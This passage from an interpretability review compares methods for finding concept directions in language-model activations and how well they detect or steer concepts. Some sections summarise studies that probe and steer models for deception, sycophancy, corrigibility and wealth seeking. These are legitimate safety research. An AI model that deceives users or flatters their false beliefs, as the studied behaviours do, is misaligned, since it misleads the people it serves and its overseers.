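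The methods also agree less closely in the newer models. In StableLM-3B, the DAS and k-means directions are 73 degrees apart. In Gemma-2B, the k-means and logistic regression directions have a cosine of 0.46, and even logistic regression and the mean difference have only 0.81. All of these cosines are well above chance, so the methods do find something in common. But the view that they find the same direction with a little noise fits GPT-2 small and Pythia-2.8b much better than the other three models.

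Two directions with a cosine of 0.99 can still give different results. Tigges and colleagues also measured how a word's score along the sentiment direction changes when the text negates it, as in "Don't doubt it". Between the first and tenth layers of GPT-2 small, the median change was 86% for the direction found by logistic regression but 45% for the mean difference. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 27 examples. But a large gap is possible, because a small difference between two directions can change the scores a lot if the activations extend far along that difference.

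### From similar directions to similar effects

A first-layer activation is still close to the embedding of a single word, so those cosines mostly reflect how the model stores the sentiment of individual adjectives. It is harder to tell whether the methods find the direction that the model uses to judge a whole sentence. Tigges and colleagues tested this with patching experiments on a different model, Pythia-1.4b. They found the directions on their toy movie reviews and tested them on 460 pairs of phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains real reviews with human labels. They reported each method's result at its best layer.

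| Direction | Average change in the score difference between "Positive" and "Negative" | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| Mean difference | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| K-means | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| First principal component | 17.8% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0.1% | 0.6% |

DAS flipped three times as many answers as the mean difference, but its average effect on the score difference was only 1.7 times as large. Counting flips exaggerates the gap because an answer flips only when the change reaches 50%, where 100% means that the score difference has completely reversed. The average change for DAS is close to 50%, and the average for the mean difference is well below it. The gap in flips is therefore easier to reconcile with the idea that both methods approximate one direction than it first appears.

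Two fairly similar directions could produce a gap of that size. If DAS found the true direction and effects fell with the square of the cosine, as in the linear case above, a cosine of about 0.76 between the mean difference and DAS directions would explain the gap. Their first-layer cosines were 0.87 in GPT-2 small and 0.86 in Pythia-2.8b, so 0.76 in a middle layer of Pythia-1.4b would not be surprising. The patching results are therefore equally compatible with a single direction that the mean difference estimates rather poorly and with a systematic difference between the direction that separates positive from negative words and the direction that changes the model's answer. The published cosines do not distinguish between these explanations, because they come from other models and from the first layer.

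Other results are better evidence that a sentiment direction exists than that it is unique. When Tigges and colleagues ablated the DAS direction at every token and layer of Pythia-2.8b, accuracy on treebank sentences fell from 100% to 62%, where chance is 50%. Ablating random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%. They also used DAS to patch two or three dimensions in Pythia-1.4b. The share of flipped treebank answers fell from 53.5% with one dimension to 49.0% with two and 39.4% with three, so the extra dimensions seem to have captured details of the toy reviews. If several unrelated directions had each carried a different part of sentiment that mattered for both datasets, a larger subspace should have helped.

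Still, Tigges and colleagues wondered whether they had found a universal sentiment direction or only the main component shared by several more specific directions. They also warned that DAS might overfit or push activations outside their normal range.

### Patching through a direction the model does not use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) turned that second worry into a general objection to patching. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, they showed that patching along a direction can change the output exactly as expected even if the model does not normally use that direction to carry the concept.

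Their simplest example is a network that copies its input. It turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero. Only the third carries the input to the output.

Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden numbers are (1, 0, 1), and we patch in components from an input of 5, where they are (5, 0, 5). Patching the third number gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. We can instead patch along the direction halfway between the first two axes, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The difference along this direction comes entirely from the first number, but patching adds 2 to both the first and second numbers. This gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Both patches produce the expected output, even though their directions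 are perpendicular.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. Each sentence in the task mentions two people and then repeats one of the names, as in "Mary and John visited a shop, and John handed a drink to". The model should predict the other name, "Mary". Earlier research found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads that use this signal to copy the other name. The feedforward block in layer 8 contributes little to the task. The effect can still occur there because the block computes 3,072 hidden numbers and then compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no influence on its output.

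They ran DAS on these hidden activations. Patching along the resulting direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that could not influence the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Replacing the entire hidden activation slightly increased the preference for the correct name. They even found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, which suggests that the effect depends little on what the block has learned.

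Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argued that directions everyone accepts also fail the test of removing the ineffective part. In the copying network, they split the direction of the third number into a part that cannot affect the output and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remainder gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

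This counterexample depends on the length of the remainder. Directional patching normally uses a vector of length 1, and Makelov and colleagues define their test by the line that the remainder spans. Patching with the remainder rescaled to length 1 gives an output of 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the shortfall larger, but in this network it removes the shortfall. The rescaled test also passes the suspicious direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, whose effective part lies on the same line, so this example does not support Makelov and colleagues either. The copying network shows that two perpendicular directions can both patch perfectly, but this test cannot determine which one the network uses.

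Wu and colleagues objected more strongly to the experiments. The direction in the feedforward block flipped only 4.2% of the model's answers, which they considered a failure to find anything. The model's preference can fall by a large fraction without changing its answer. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference has halved but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that shifts the preference halfway matters even if it flips few answers alone. Wu and colleagues also criticised a second experiment, on factual recall, because DAS learned a direction from a single pair of facts. Many directions could produce the desired answer for one pair, and they would probably not work for other facts.

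The disagreement is largely about what to call a direction that works under patching but seems to do nothing in normal operation. Wu and colleagues regard such directions as real facts about the network, so a concept can have several legitimate directions. They note that there is more than one way to describe how the copying network copies its input. Makelov and colleagues would call some of these directions spurious, so patching alone cannot identify the right one. On either view, showing that a direction patches well does not show that it is the only good answer.

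This does not directly undermine the gender and sentiment results, because both studies patched the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching there because, at a given token, every earlier component has to pass its output through the stream, whereas a signal can bypass a feedforward block. In the name task, DAS found a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that reduced the preference for the correct name by 140.7%. Removing the part of the direction that the name-copying heads could not read lowered this reduction only to 127.5%. Wu and colleagues reproduced the result, flipping about 70% of answers.

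That direction had a cosine of 0.78 with the gradient of the heads' attention to the two names, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. This is good evidence for a shared direction, because the gradient came from a known mechanism and DAS used only the model's answers. But the two directions were 39 degrees apart, and patching along the DAS direction flipped 74.8% of answers, compared with 45.1% for the gradient. Makelov and colleagues suggest that DAS did better because its direction can influence all the later heads, while they computed the gradient for only three. If so, the directions differ because the methods measure slightly different things, and more data would not make them match.

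## The view that detecting and changing a concept need different directions

In an experiment on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, a direction that detected gender well had almost no influence on the model's text. The experimenter trained a linear classifier on activations between layers 23 and 24 to tell sentences about men from sentences about women, then ablated the classifier's direction, which is the first round of INLP. A new classifier still reached 90% accuracy, down from 95%, and the model's text hardly changed. Ablating the direction that RLACE found lowered accuracy to about 50% (chance), and the model sometimes generated "she" where "he" was appropriate. Directions for the political left and right gave the same result.

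The gender directions found by the classifier and by RLACE had a cosine of 0.6, so they were 53 degrees apart. The two gender groups separated most cleanly along the classifier's direction but lay furthest apart along RLACE's, and the model relied much more on RLACE's. The experimenter had first concluded that the model relied least on the directions along which its activations differed most. This was wrong because the titles of two plots had been swapped.

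Geometry explains part of this. RLACE's exact solution is the difference between the class averages, Δμ. Ablating a direction whose cosine with Δμ is 0.6 leaves √(1 − 0.6²) = 80% of the distance between those averages. If the later layers depend only on the component along Δμ, the effect of gender on the output falls by 0.6² = 36%, which may be too little to change most pronouns.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues explain why a classifier's direction can differ so much from the mean difference. A maximum-margin direction depends only on the outermost points of each class. Two datasets with the same outline therefore give the same direction, even if the points are spread evenly in one dataset and bunched at one end of the outline in the other. Removing that direction guarantees only that a new classifier will get at least one point wrong. In the bunched dataset, a new classifier can still get most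 points right because the class averages remain far apart.

Ravfogel and colleagues dealt with this by running more rounds of INLP. In word vectors, INLP improved scores on a word-similarity benchmark and reduced some measures of bias more than removing the mean difference did. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvements by removing the mean difference and then some random directions. INLP's later directions could therefore produce these benefits without having anything to do with gender.

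### Filters and patterns

A probe's weight vector is a filter, which combines an activation's coordinates into a score, giving less weight to noisy ones. The mean difference is a pattern, which describes how the activations change when the concept is present. The best filter and the true pattern generally point in different directions, even with unlimited data.

Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they trained linear classifiers on brain recordings and wanted to know which regions carried the information. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* notes that such classifiers often give weight to a source with no relevant signal because doing so cancels noise. Another brain study, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, gives a hypothetical example with two measurements.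 The first equals the quantity of interest minus some noise, and the second is the noise alone. Their sum is the quantity of interest, so the best filter is (1, 1). But only the first measurement changes with the quantity, so the pattern is (1, 0), and its cosine with the filter is 0.71.

In 2014, Stefan Haufe and colleagues showed how to get from a filter to its pattern: multiply the filter by the covariance of the data. Sadeghi and Becker apply this to the discriminant direction, w = Σ⁻¹Δμ. With two classes of equal size, the covariance of all the activations together is C = Σ + ¼ΔμΔμᵀ, so

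Cw = ΣΣ⁻¹Δμ + ¼Δμ(ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ) = (1 + ¼ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ)Δμ

The expression in brackets is a number, so Cw points along the mean difference. If the classes differ in size, π(1 − π) replaces ¼, where π is the share of texts with the concept. In the two-number example with Δμ = (4, 1) and Σ = diag(16, 1), the discriminant w is (0.25, 1), and C has 20 and 1.25 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. Cw is then (6, 1.5), which is 1.5 times Δμ.

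The discriminant and the mean difference had a cosine of only 0.47 in that example, even though each can be computed exactly from the other and the covariance. A probe and a mean difference can therefore have a low cosine even when both methods work perfectly.

Adding the pattern to an activation imitates what happens when the concept is present, so there is reason to expect it to work for steering. But Haufe's identity does not show that the pattern steers better than the filter. The later layers also have to extract the concept despite the noise, and they may use their own filter to do so. Suppose they add the two measurements in the brain example. Steering one unit along the pattern (1, 0) raises the sum by 1, while steering one unit along the filter raises it by 1.41. Only experiments can show which direction works better in a language model.

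### Early comparisons of probes and mean differences

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trace the evidence for this view to work on truthfulness by Kenneth Li and colleagues in 2023. Li's group steered the outputs of selected attention heads along three directions: a logistic regression probe, the mean difference, and a direction found without labels. The mean difference clearly worked best. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark later found that the mean difference also had the largest causal effect on a model's judgments of true and false statements. As a classifier, the mean difference was worse than logistic regression in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but about as good in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions.

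Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, offered a theoretical reason. They asked which constant vector v, added to the activation for the unwanted response in each contrast pair, brings it closest to the activation for the wanted one:

minimise the average of ‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖²

An average minimises squared error, so the solution is the average of h₊ − h₋, which is the mean difference. The theorem concerns how well steering reproduces other activations. It would imply the best effect on the output only if the later layers were equally sensitive to errors in every direction.

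Im and Li also tested seven behaviours, including corrigibility and wealth seeking, in a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters. Steering with the mean difference made the average probability of the target answer 6 to 27 percentage points higher than steering with a classifier's direction did. But the vectors also differed in length. Im and Li set the length of the classifier's vector to one standard deviation of the activations along it, and multiplied every vector by at most 3. In their illustration, a vector scaled this way is much too short. The classifier's direction may therefore have done worse partly because its vector was too short.

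According to Sadeghi and Becker's summary of AxBench, a 2025 benchmark of steering methods, a probe and the mean difference could detect concepts equally well but have different effects when used to intervene. All of these studies compared a few fixed directions, so they could not show whether a direction between the two would work better than either.

### Detection and steering along one family of directions

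Sadeghi and Becker tested directions ranging from the discriminant to the mean difference, using the family w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ. They tried 13 values of λ from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, where τ is the average within-class variance per dimension, as well as Δμ itself. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, each at a layer slightly before the middle.

The truthfulness experiment used true and false answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The steering effect was the change in how much more likely the true answer was than the best false one under the model. The sentiment experiment used 2,000 Yelp reviews. Each prompt was the first 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the steering effect was the change in the log-odds of words such as "great" against words such as "terrible".

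A direction can look effective because it disturbs the model more. To control for this, they measured how much each direction changed the next-token probabilities after 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia, and compared all directions at strengths that produced the same average change. This is fairer than comparing vectors of equal length, though directions that disturb the model equally on neutral text may not do so on the questions and reviews.

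Detection was best near λ = τ in all six combinations of concept and model, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was best much closer to the mean difference. Each range in the table contains the values of λ within one standard error of the best result.

| Concept | Model | Best range for detection | Best range for steering | Effect at λ = τ, relative to Δμ | Same, with matched texts |
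|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 100% | 54% |

The direction that best detected truthfulness had between a fifth and two thirds of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, the best detector had 99% to 111% of the mean difference's steering effect, and directions between the two had 27% to 56% more effect than the mean difference on new reviews.

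The order was more consistent than the sizes. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment at ten depths in each model. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best directions for steering were closer to the mean difference than the best directions for detection, although the two ranges overlapped in four of the 59. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer at all. The order was the same when they allowed between a quarter and four times as much disturbance. It was also the same in the four combinations where they could run a comparable test that rotated activations instead of adding to them.

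In Gemma, the mean difference steered both truthfulness and sentiment, even though it detected them very poorly, with an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment. This is possible because large variation along a direction makes individual texts hard to tell apart by their scores, but steering shifts every activation by the same vector and does not have to distinguish between texts.

A simple calculation reproduces most of the results. Suppose the behaviour responds only to the part of the push along Δμ. The effect of a direction relative to Δμ is then

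(its permitted strength / the permitted strength of Δμ) × cos(direction, Δμ)

Directions at the detecting end of the family had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with Δμ. They disturbed neutral text less, but could be applied only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strongly as Δμ, which did not make up for the low cosine. Further along the family, the cosine is close to 1 and the permitted strength can still be higher than for Δμ. For truthfulness in Qwen at λ = 100τ, the calculation gives 1.11, and the measured value was 1.12. An intermediate direction can therefore work better than the mean difference, even if only movement along the mean difference matters, because it causes less disturbance elsewhere.

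Across all the directions in the family, predicted and measured effects had a correlation of at least 0.91 in each of the six cases. But the calculation underestimated the effects in Gemma and the sentiment gains in Llama and Qwen, so some of the movement perpendicular to Δμ must have helped.

### The effect of using the same texts

The sentiment results come partly from a mismatch between the texts used to compute the directions and those used for steering. The probe read the first 120 words of a review, while the steered model read 24 words and the phrase about the overall experience. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, the direction at λ = τ had only 22% to 54% of the mean difference's effect. The advantage of intermediate directions disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen. With matched texts, the sentiment results look much more like those for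 truthfulness.

The results for truthfulness in Gemma changed in the opposite way. Matching the texts meant dropping an instruction that told the model to answer literally and cautiously. Without it, the mean difference lost about two thirds of its effect, and the direction at λ = τ steered 30% better than the mean difference did. The best steering directions still had larger λ than the best detectors, at 3τ to 10τ compared with 0.3τ to τ. The evidence therefore supports using different directions for detecting and steering more strongly than it supports always steering with the mean difference.

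The difference was also smaller for a third concept, whether the model could answer a question. Sadeghi and Becker steered models toward saying "I don't know" to factual questions from the PopQA dataset. On questions that the model answered wrongly and inconsistently, steering with the mean difference raised the share of "I don't know" responses by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Steering with the probe direction raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points, so the probe direction was clearly worse only in Llama.

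### Moving directions between models

Filters and patterns also need different conversions when researchers move them from one model to another. Suppose model B stores the same two numbers as model A but doubles the first, so that an activation (x, y) in A becomes (2x, y) in B. A steering vector (1, 1) has to become (2, 1) to have the same effect in B, but a probe (1, 1), which computes x + y in A, has to become (0.5, 1) to give the same score.

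Suppose linear maps M and N approximately convert activations between two activation spaces, A and B, so that h_B ≈ M h_A and h_A ≈ N h_B, leaving out constant terms. Adding a steering vector δ to h_A moves h_B by Mδ, so Mδ is the translated steering vector. A probe with direction w has the score w · h_A ≈ w · (N h_B) = (Nᵀw) · h_B, so Nᵀw is the translated probe. The two translation rules agree if the map is a pure rotation, but not in general.

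Sadeghi and Becker fitted such maps on neutral text, with no examples of the concepts. Across twelve combinations of concept and model pair, a translated probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probe. A translated mean difference kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect. This was a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of the 12 combinations, but the percentages are hard to compare because AUROC changes little near its maximum. When the probe was scored by how many standard deviations separate the classes, it did better than the mean difference in only 9 of the 12. The maps also fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, which may account for some of the loss in steering.

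Using the wrong rule did much more damage. When Sadeghi and Becker translated probes into Gemma with the steering rule, the probes kept at most 17% of their above-chance performance. Gemma's mean differences had 62% to 81% of the normal steering effect in the other models when translated with the steering rule, but almost none when translated with the probe rule. The need for separate rules follows from algebra, but these results show that using the right one makes a large difference in real models.

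### The parts of a direction that later layers use

The experiments with w(λ) do not explain why movement along the mean difference affects the output more. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, trace the effect through the later layers. They represent a concept by a set of words that express it, and write the effect of a small push on the total probability of those words as a product:

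change in probability ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity measures how strongly the push changes the scores of tokens in general. Responsiveness equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the total probability of the concept's words before the push. It is 0.5 when P is 0.5 and about 0.03 when P is 0.001. Alignment is the correlation between how much a token's score changes and whether the token is one of the concept's words. If alignment is negative, the push suppresses the concept.

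Across 50 concepts and four models, the typical capacity of a mean difference was 26% higher than that of a probe and 90% higher than that of a random direction. A direction with 26% more capacity should produce a given disturbance at a strength 1.26 times lower. This fits fairly well with Sadeghi and Becker's results, in which the mean difference reached the limit at a strength 1.3 to 1.5 times lower than directions at the detecting end. But their comparison already compensated for low capacity by applying those directions at higher strength. The remaining weakness of those directions must therefore come mainly from poor alignment, meaning that they changed the output but less of the change went toward the concept.

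Shafran and Geva also found that most of the output's sensitivity was concentrated in a few dozen directions out of several thousand. They trained "causal probes" that could use only the 128 directions with the highest capacity. These probes classified texts with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes. Their median steering score, which combined expression of the concept with fluency, was higher than that of ordinary probes by 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma. Each direction was used at its own best strength, so stronger steering alone does not explain the improvement. The causal probes often steered about as well as the mean difference.

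The direction that best detects a concept is a poor choice for steering, but one that detects it slightly less accurately can steer much better. A researcher may therefore be able to use one direction for both purposes by giving up only a few points of detection accuracy.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) found something similar in a finer analysis of a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features, and ranked the features by their alignment with the probe and by their importance to the model's answers. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating features that ranked high on both measures flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Ablating the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. The features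 that mattered only to the probe did change its score, so they were useful for detection.

But a concept may not have a single best steering direction. Shafran and Geva computed the direction that most promoted a concept in each text separately. The directions for the same concept were nearly perpendicular in the early layers, and even in later layers their cosines stayed below 0.2 in most of the models. In any given text, a direction computed from another text had at most 40% of the alignment of the text's own direction. A mean difference may therefore steer well on average and still be far from the best direction for any particular text.

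### A reversal for sycophancy

The pattern does not hold for every behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio compared directions for deception, awareness of high stakes, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tried averaging the tokens in a text, using only the last token, and using an attention probe, which learns a weight for each token along with its logistic regression.

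To measure steering, they gave the model a transcript without the behaviour, steered the transcript's activations, and asked whether the behaviour was present. They recorded how far the answer moved from "no" toward "yes", on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the normal gap between transcripts with and without the behaviour. The results below are for test data that differed from the training data, and the steering results are for the strongest steering.

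| | Deception (role-play) | High stakes | Sycophancy (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (AUROC): | | | |
| Mean difference, averaged tokens | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Logistic regression, averaged tokens | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Mean difference, last token | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Attention probe | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Steering: | | | |
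| Mean difference, averaged tokens | 0.35 | 1.34 | 0.40 |
| Logistic regression, averaged tokens | 0.04 | 0.32 | below 0.07 |
| Attention probe | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

For deception and high stakes, logistic regression detected best and the mean difference steered best. For sycophancy, the last-token mean difference detected best and the attention probe steered best, but Bajwa and Poesio did not test steering with the last-token mean difference. They think the data may partly explain the results. The sycophantic and honest replies followed a template and differed only at the end, as in "I think 18 − 12 = 5" and "I think 18 − 12 = 6". Averaging over the tokens diluted that difference, while the attention probe learned to give the answer more weight.

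The table supports their explanation. With averaged tokens, logistic regression detected sycophancy slightly better than the mean difference, as it did the other two behaviours. The mean difference did better only when the tokens were treated differently, and even then the confidence intervals of the two best detectors overlap. So I don't think sycophancy is good evidence that the mean difference is inherently the better detector for some concepts.

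The results for deception and high stakes also need some caution, because the way steering strength was set favoured the mean difference. One unit of steering was meant to move the average activation without the behaviour onto the average activation with it. Steering along any other direction can only match the two averages' scores along that direction. If that direction's cosine with the mean difference is c, the required push is only c times as long, and its component along the mean difference is c² as large. At a cosine of 0.5, the probe would get half the push and a quarter of the movement along the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker generally pushed harder with the probes, so their comparison is the stronger evidence.

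The apparent effect of steering also depends on how it is measured. A second language model scored how strongly the steered model's own replies showed each behaviour, and on the new test data most scores hardly changed. For sycophancy, a moderate push along the mean difference brought the replies' score to 9.4 out of 10, but it moved the model's judgment of transcripts in the wrong direction and lowered the coherence of the replies from 8.2 to 4.2. So a direction that changes how a model judges a behaviour may not be the best one for making the model behave that way.

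### Detecting one thing and changing another

The mean difference can fail at steering altogether, as it did when Galeone and colleagues tried to make a Gemma model refuse questions about invented things. They suggest that it picked up differences in prompt structure. It may also have failed because it separated invented things from real ones, whereas the aim was to separate refusals from answers. A model can represent that "Norlandia" is unfamiliar and still name its capital.

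Galeone and colleagues also used a different method for the refusal direction, computing it from the output vectors of words such as "cannot". Its angle of 83 degrees to their main detection direction therefore reflects a difference in concept as well as in use. They then rotated the detection direction 15 degrees toward the refusal direction. The rotated direction still had a cosine of 0.97 with the original detector, and steering with it raised refusals from 13% to 60% on a separate set of questions about plausible-sounding inventions.

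In the same study, a single direction was enough to both detect and change one behaviour. When Gemma answers in JSON, a data format, it normally puts the answer inside code-block markers. Subtracting the output vector for the code marker from the one for an opening brace gave a direction that detected this habit and stopped it in every test. But the difference between the mean activations with and without the markers was almost perpendicular to that direction. So even when one direction can serve both purposes, a standard method may return a very different one.

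## The view that many unrelated directions serve equally well

Perpendicular vectors can have exactly the same effect, so two methods that return nearly perpendicular directions, as in the JSON example, may both be right. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (a, b). The next layer adds the first to the second, which gives (a, a + b), and the model's output is the second coordinate, a + b. Steering by either (1, 0) or (0, 1) raises the output by 1, so someone who could see only the output would have no reason to prefer one vector to the other.

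According to the third view, language models allow so many such substitutes that a low cosine between two working directions is normal and is not evidence against either.

### The null-space argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give the general form of the argument. For a text x and a small push v at one layer, the change in the model's output scores is approximately

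change in scores ≈ J(x)v

Here J(x), the Jacobian, is a matrix of derivatives, with one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each coordinate of the activation. The vectors v₀ for which J(x)v₀ = 0 form its null space. Adding any multiple of such a vector to v changes nothing:

J(x)(v + βv₀) = J(x)v

If the null space contains any vector besides zero, infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect. In the two-number example, J is (1, 1) and v₀ = (−1, 1) is in its null space. Adding v₀ to (1, 0) gives (0, 1), which has the same effect. Collecting more texts does not help to tell such vectors apart if v₀ is in the null space for all of the texts, because the outputs then don't depend on how much of v₀ a steering vector includes.

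Venkatesh and Kurapath list several extra assumptions that can restore a unique answer, such as that the true vector has few nonzero coordinates or that it changes in a known way from layer to layer. The first assumption is hard to justify in the residual stream, where the individual coordinates have no special status.

The argument allows vectors with the same effect to have low cosines, but they have to be longer to compensate. Take a single output, such as the score of "she" minus the score of "he", and let g be its gradient. A small push v changes this output by g · v, so the best direction is along g. For any set of perpendicular unit vectors, the squares of g's components along them add up to at most the squared length of g. So if n perpendicular unit vectors all have the same effect, each has at most 1/√n of the effect of a unit vector in the best direction. This limit is 71% for two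 vectors and 10% for a hundred, so each of the hundred would have to be at least ten times as long to match the best direction's effect.

### Whether the null space is shared across texts

Two vectors are fully equivalent only if they have the same effect on every text, so their difference must be in the null space of every J(x). Suppose that on some texts the layer in the example subtracts a from b instead of adding it. On those texts, (1, 0) lowers the output by 1 and (0, 1) raises it by 1. Only the zero vector is in both null spaces, so testing both kinds of text would distinguish the two vectors. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, if each text's output depended on a different set of 100 dimensions, 41 texts would be enough to leave only the zero vector in every null space.

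Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that all texts may depend on the same few dimensions, in which case the shared null space stays large. They illustrate this possibility but do not measure it. Shafran and Geva's results give evidence both for and against it. The output was most sensitive to a few dozen directions, but the direction that best promoted a concept varied greatly from text to text.

Even for a single text, the exact null space may be tiny. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the map from a middle layer to the last one is the identity matrix plus a correction, and such a matrix normally has an inverse. The final normalisation step discards one dimension, the length of the last activation, but the corresponding direction depends on the text. There is probably a large set of directions to which the output is only weakly sensitive. Many vectors could then have similar effects, but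 not an infinite family of them, because large multiples of a weak direction still change the output. If the output is 1% as sensitive to v₀ as to v, then adding 100v₀ changes it as much as adding v does.

To estimate the size of the null space, Venkatesh and Kurapath collected activations from 200 prompts and counted the directions along which they varied noticeably. They found 57 to 63 such directions in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 116 to 139 in the 2,048 dimensions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. By their formula, 93% to 99% of the dimensions would then be inert, but they report 86% to 94%.

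This procedure measures only how activations vary, so it can miss directions that affect the output. In Makelov and colleagues' copying network, for example, the second hidden number is always zero, yet changing it changes the output. The procedure also can't find more directions than it has activations, so 200 prompts with one activation each can reveal at most 200 directions, however many the output depends on. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions along which activations don't vary are the same as those that don't affect the output.

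### Tests on five traits

Their experiments covered formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in the same two models. In one, they steered with the mean difference v, then with v plus a random perpendicular vector of the same length, and compared how strongly the texts showed the trait. According to the abstract of a workshop version of *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, the altered vectors were 95% to 100% as effective as the original.

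The altered vector still contains all of v, and its cosine with v is 0.71. The experiment therefore shows that steering can still work when an irrelevant vector is added to v, which is weaker than showing that an unrelated vector can replace v. The addition did affect truthfulness and agreeableness, for which the two sets of texts differed by about 0.7 standard deviations on ordinary prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy trait classifiers, but noise increases the standard deviation of a classifier's scores, which would normally make the standardised difference smaller.

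The added vectors were not in the null space, because adding them changed the output scores. For formality in Qwen, steering with v moved the scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them by another 40.9. Across the ten combinations of model and trait, adding the perpendicular vector moved the scores 54% to 105% as far as steering with v did.

Venkatesh and Kurapath rely more on a different comparison. Replacing v with a random vector moved the scores by 57.8 for formality in Qwen, further than adding the perpendicular vector did. But replacing v also removes its effect. If v and the random vector move the scores in unrelated directions, the distance should be about √(43.7² + 40.9²) = 59.9. The same calculation comes within 15% of the reported distance in all ten combinations, so the comparison is not evidence that the perpendicular vectors are special.

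Venkatesh and Kurapath also suggest that the extra push spreads its effect across the vocabulary without consistently favouring the trait. This is plausible, but it concerns one trait score, and the texts may still differ in other ways.

Comparing the mean difference with the first principal component is more relevant, because neither vector contains the other. Their cosines ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, while the trait scores of the texts they produced differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. The low cosines alone are not surprising, because the first principal component follows whatever varies most between contrast pairs, and Im and Li point out that this need not be the concept.

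The similar effects are harder to interpret. If a linear approximation holds, two unit vectors with a cosine of −0.54 can have equal effects, each at most 48% of the best direction's effect. The two vectors could therefore be equivalent, but their scores would also be similar if both had little effect. For example, if the mean difference raised formality by 0.13 standard deviations and the principal component lowered it by 0.13, their scores would differ by only 0.26.

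Ruling this out requires comparing steered with unsteered text. Venkatesh and Kurapath state that their vectors reliably shift behaviour in the intended direction, but they do not report trait scores for unsteered text. The large changes in output scores show that the mean difference affected the model, but they do not show that it affected the trait. Without the unsteered scores, this experiment is weak evidence that vectors with low or negative cosines can steer equally well.

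### Vectors found by optimisation

In *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, Jacob G-W (2024) started with a vector that, when applied at layer 8, made a small Qwen chat model answer ordinary questions with Python code. G-W then used gradient descent to find another layer 8 vector that produced the same average activation at layer 16 on one prompt, while staying perpendicular to all the vectors already found. Although the model had only 2,048 dimensions, repeating the search gave more than 800 vectors that mostly made it write code, including on other prompts.

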